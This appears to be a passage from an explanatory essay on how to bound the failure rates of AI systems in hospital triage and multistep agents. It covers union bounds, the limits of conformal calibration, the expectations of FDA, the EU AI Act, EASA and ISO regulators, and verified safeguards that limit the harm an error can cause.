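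Suppose the hospitals now want an AI agent to handle referrals in 20 steps, from reading the doctor's letter to booking the scan. Each step is right 95% of the time. The union bound on the failure rate is 20 × 5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. Every referral could in fact fail, because if each one goes wrong at exactly one step and the errors are spread evenly across the steps, each step is still right 95% of the time. If the failures were independent, 36% of referrals would be free of errors, and 95% would be if the failures always occurred together.

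To guarantee 95% overall, the engineers have to divide the allowed 5% error among the 20 steps, so each step must be right 99.75% of the time. Assuming independence would lower this requirement only to 99.74%. Conformal calibration at 99.75% needs at least 399 examples of each step, compared with 19 at 95%. For 95% confidence in all 20 thresholds together, the engineers also have to divide the allowed chance of an unlucky calibration set among the steps, which raises the minimum to 2,394 examples of each.

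Testing complete referrals takes much less effort. If the agent handles 59 randomly chosen referrals without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 5% of referrals, regardless of how its steps depend on each other.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated agent

The 95% figure for each step is itself hard to defend for an agent built on a language model, because each step depends on the earlier ones. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the failure of exchangeability across such steps as a limitation of conformal coverage. If the engineers calibrated step 12 on referrals in which the first 11 steps went well, its threshold may be wrong when the agent has misread the letter at step 2.

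Many agents also report a confidence for each step. These confidences are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the steps with a confidence of 90% succeed. Developers sometimes multiply them to estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a simple counterexample. Two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss, and the agent correctly reports 50% for both. The product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In general, for success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the outcomes,

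P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Beyond two steps, even knowing every pairwise correlation does not determine the answer.

Multiplying the steps' success probabilities is correct if each is the probability that a step succeeds *given that all earlier steps did*. Twenty such probabilities of at least 95% guarantee an overall success rate of at least 35.8%. But only tasks with no earlier failure can be used to estimate the probability for a later step. With 1,000 recorded tasks and a 5% failure rate at each step, about 377 reach step 20 without an error.

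All of this assumes that a task succeeds exactly when every step does. Real agents can retry a failed step, which makes the union bound too pessimistic. A task can also fail even though every step met its own goal, for example when an agent correctly books a scan for the wrong complaint. Guarantees about individual steps don't cover such failures.

The survey's measurements suggest that failures tend to cluster. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts and observes the results, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate of every sequence longer than a few steps, with both models tested. With chained questions, the correlation was positive in only one of four conditions, and only slightly. Clustering in a simulated household is not evidence that a hospital agent's errors will cluster, so a safety argument cannot rely on it in place of the union bound.

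The remedy is to treat the complete task as the unit, as the triage engineers did with the patient. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise sets the goal of estimating uncertainty jointly over the whole sequence of actions. The hospitals still cannot determine from an overall failure rate when to interrupt the agent. Emailing the wrong patient is harder to undo than opening the wrong file, so sending an email may need a person's approval even if both actions are equally likely to be mistakes.

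### What regulators ask for

Of the regulators considered here, FDA comes closest to asking for the kind of evidence in the triage example. In draft guidance, FDA recommends comparing a confidence limit with a preset performance goal, and it generally does not accept a primary analysis that ignores the estimate's uncertainty. FDA also wants developers to keep test data away from the people building the model, account for repeated measurements of the same patient, and report any difference between the tested and released versions. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and FDA mentions three geographically diverse American sites as a possible minimum.

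FDA usually works with two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Under that convention, the triage test could allow five misses instead of six, and the software's chance of passing would fall from 91% to 86%. The recommendations are not binding. They were still a draft in October 2026, when FDA made finalising them a priority for the coming fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

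FDA is considering a looser approach for generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the agency suggests that exhaustive testing may be impractical for devices that use generative AI. FDA proposes to assess these devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, with extra tests of multistep work for AI agents. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring would have to detect failures that testing had not ruled out, and some patients might be harmed before it did.

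In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no failure rate or statistical method. In the instructions for use, providers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it. A confidence bound, with its population and date, would be a precise way to do this, but nothing in the article makes such a bound sufficient. Article 15 also covers poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

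The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both dates in July 2026, when the amendment that postponed the duties took effect.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing separate guidance for aviation. In November 2025, it published proposed specifications that respond to the part of the AI Act containing Article 15. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including evidence that the model generalises beyond its training data. The paper does not specify a confidence level. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for its approach to the data and the training process.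 According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), defining the conditions of operation is central to learning assurance. A statistical guarantee needs the same definition. In June 2026, EASA published a draft that extends the guidance to operations with no human user present.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on AI components whose errors could make a road vehicle unsafe. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the component from the risks to the whole vehicle, then make an assurance argument that the component meets them. That argument can include test statistics, alongside evidence about the data, the design and monitoring on the road.

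### When the failure rate is too low to test

Suppose the hospitals want at most one scanned patient in a million to suffer serious harm because of the queue. With bleeds in 5% of patients and a miss rate of up to 2%, the software sends up to one scanned patient in a thousand to the wrong queue. A safeguard, such as a nurse who regularly re-examines waiting patients, must fail for at most one in a thousand of those patients. A low failure rate among patients in general is not enough, because bleeds that the software misses may also cause few symptoms. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 3,000 patients with missed bleeds and no safeguard failures. The hospitals would see at most 40 such patients a year, so collecting that evidence would take at least 75 years.

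Formal verification can cover cases that nobody has tested, but it cannot handle large networks. The National Academies committee reports that researchers evaluate verification methods on small image datasets, at scales orders of magnitude below those of current perception models, and that it is not feasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models.

The engineers can instead verify a small program that limits the harm the network's errors can cause. In the triage system, this could be a timer that moves any unread scan to the front of the urgent queue after an hour. The program is short enough to prove correct for every possible output of the network. The proof assumes that the clock works, and the safeguard depends on having enough radiologists to read the scans. A flow restrictor in an infusion line is a physical safeguard that limits how fast a drug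 can enter a patient's body, whatever rate the software sets.

Checking every output is another option. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. This works well when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a proposed staff rota, but it does not help with triage, where checking the output means reading the scan.

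The timer also means that the hospitals need to know how often an extra hour's wait causes serious harm, rather than show that the software almost never misses a bleed. They can study this in every patient with a bleed, about 2,000 a year, instead of only the 40 or fewer that the software misses. Even with 2,000 patients a year, they cannot quickly establish a rate of one in a thousand, and patients who wait longer may differ from those who do not, so they would also need medical knowledge of how fast such bleeds progress.
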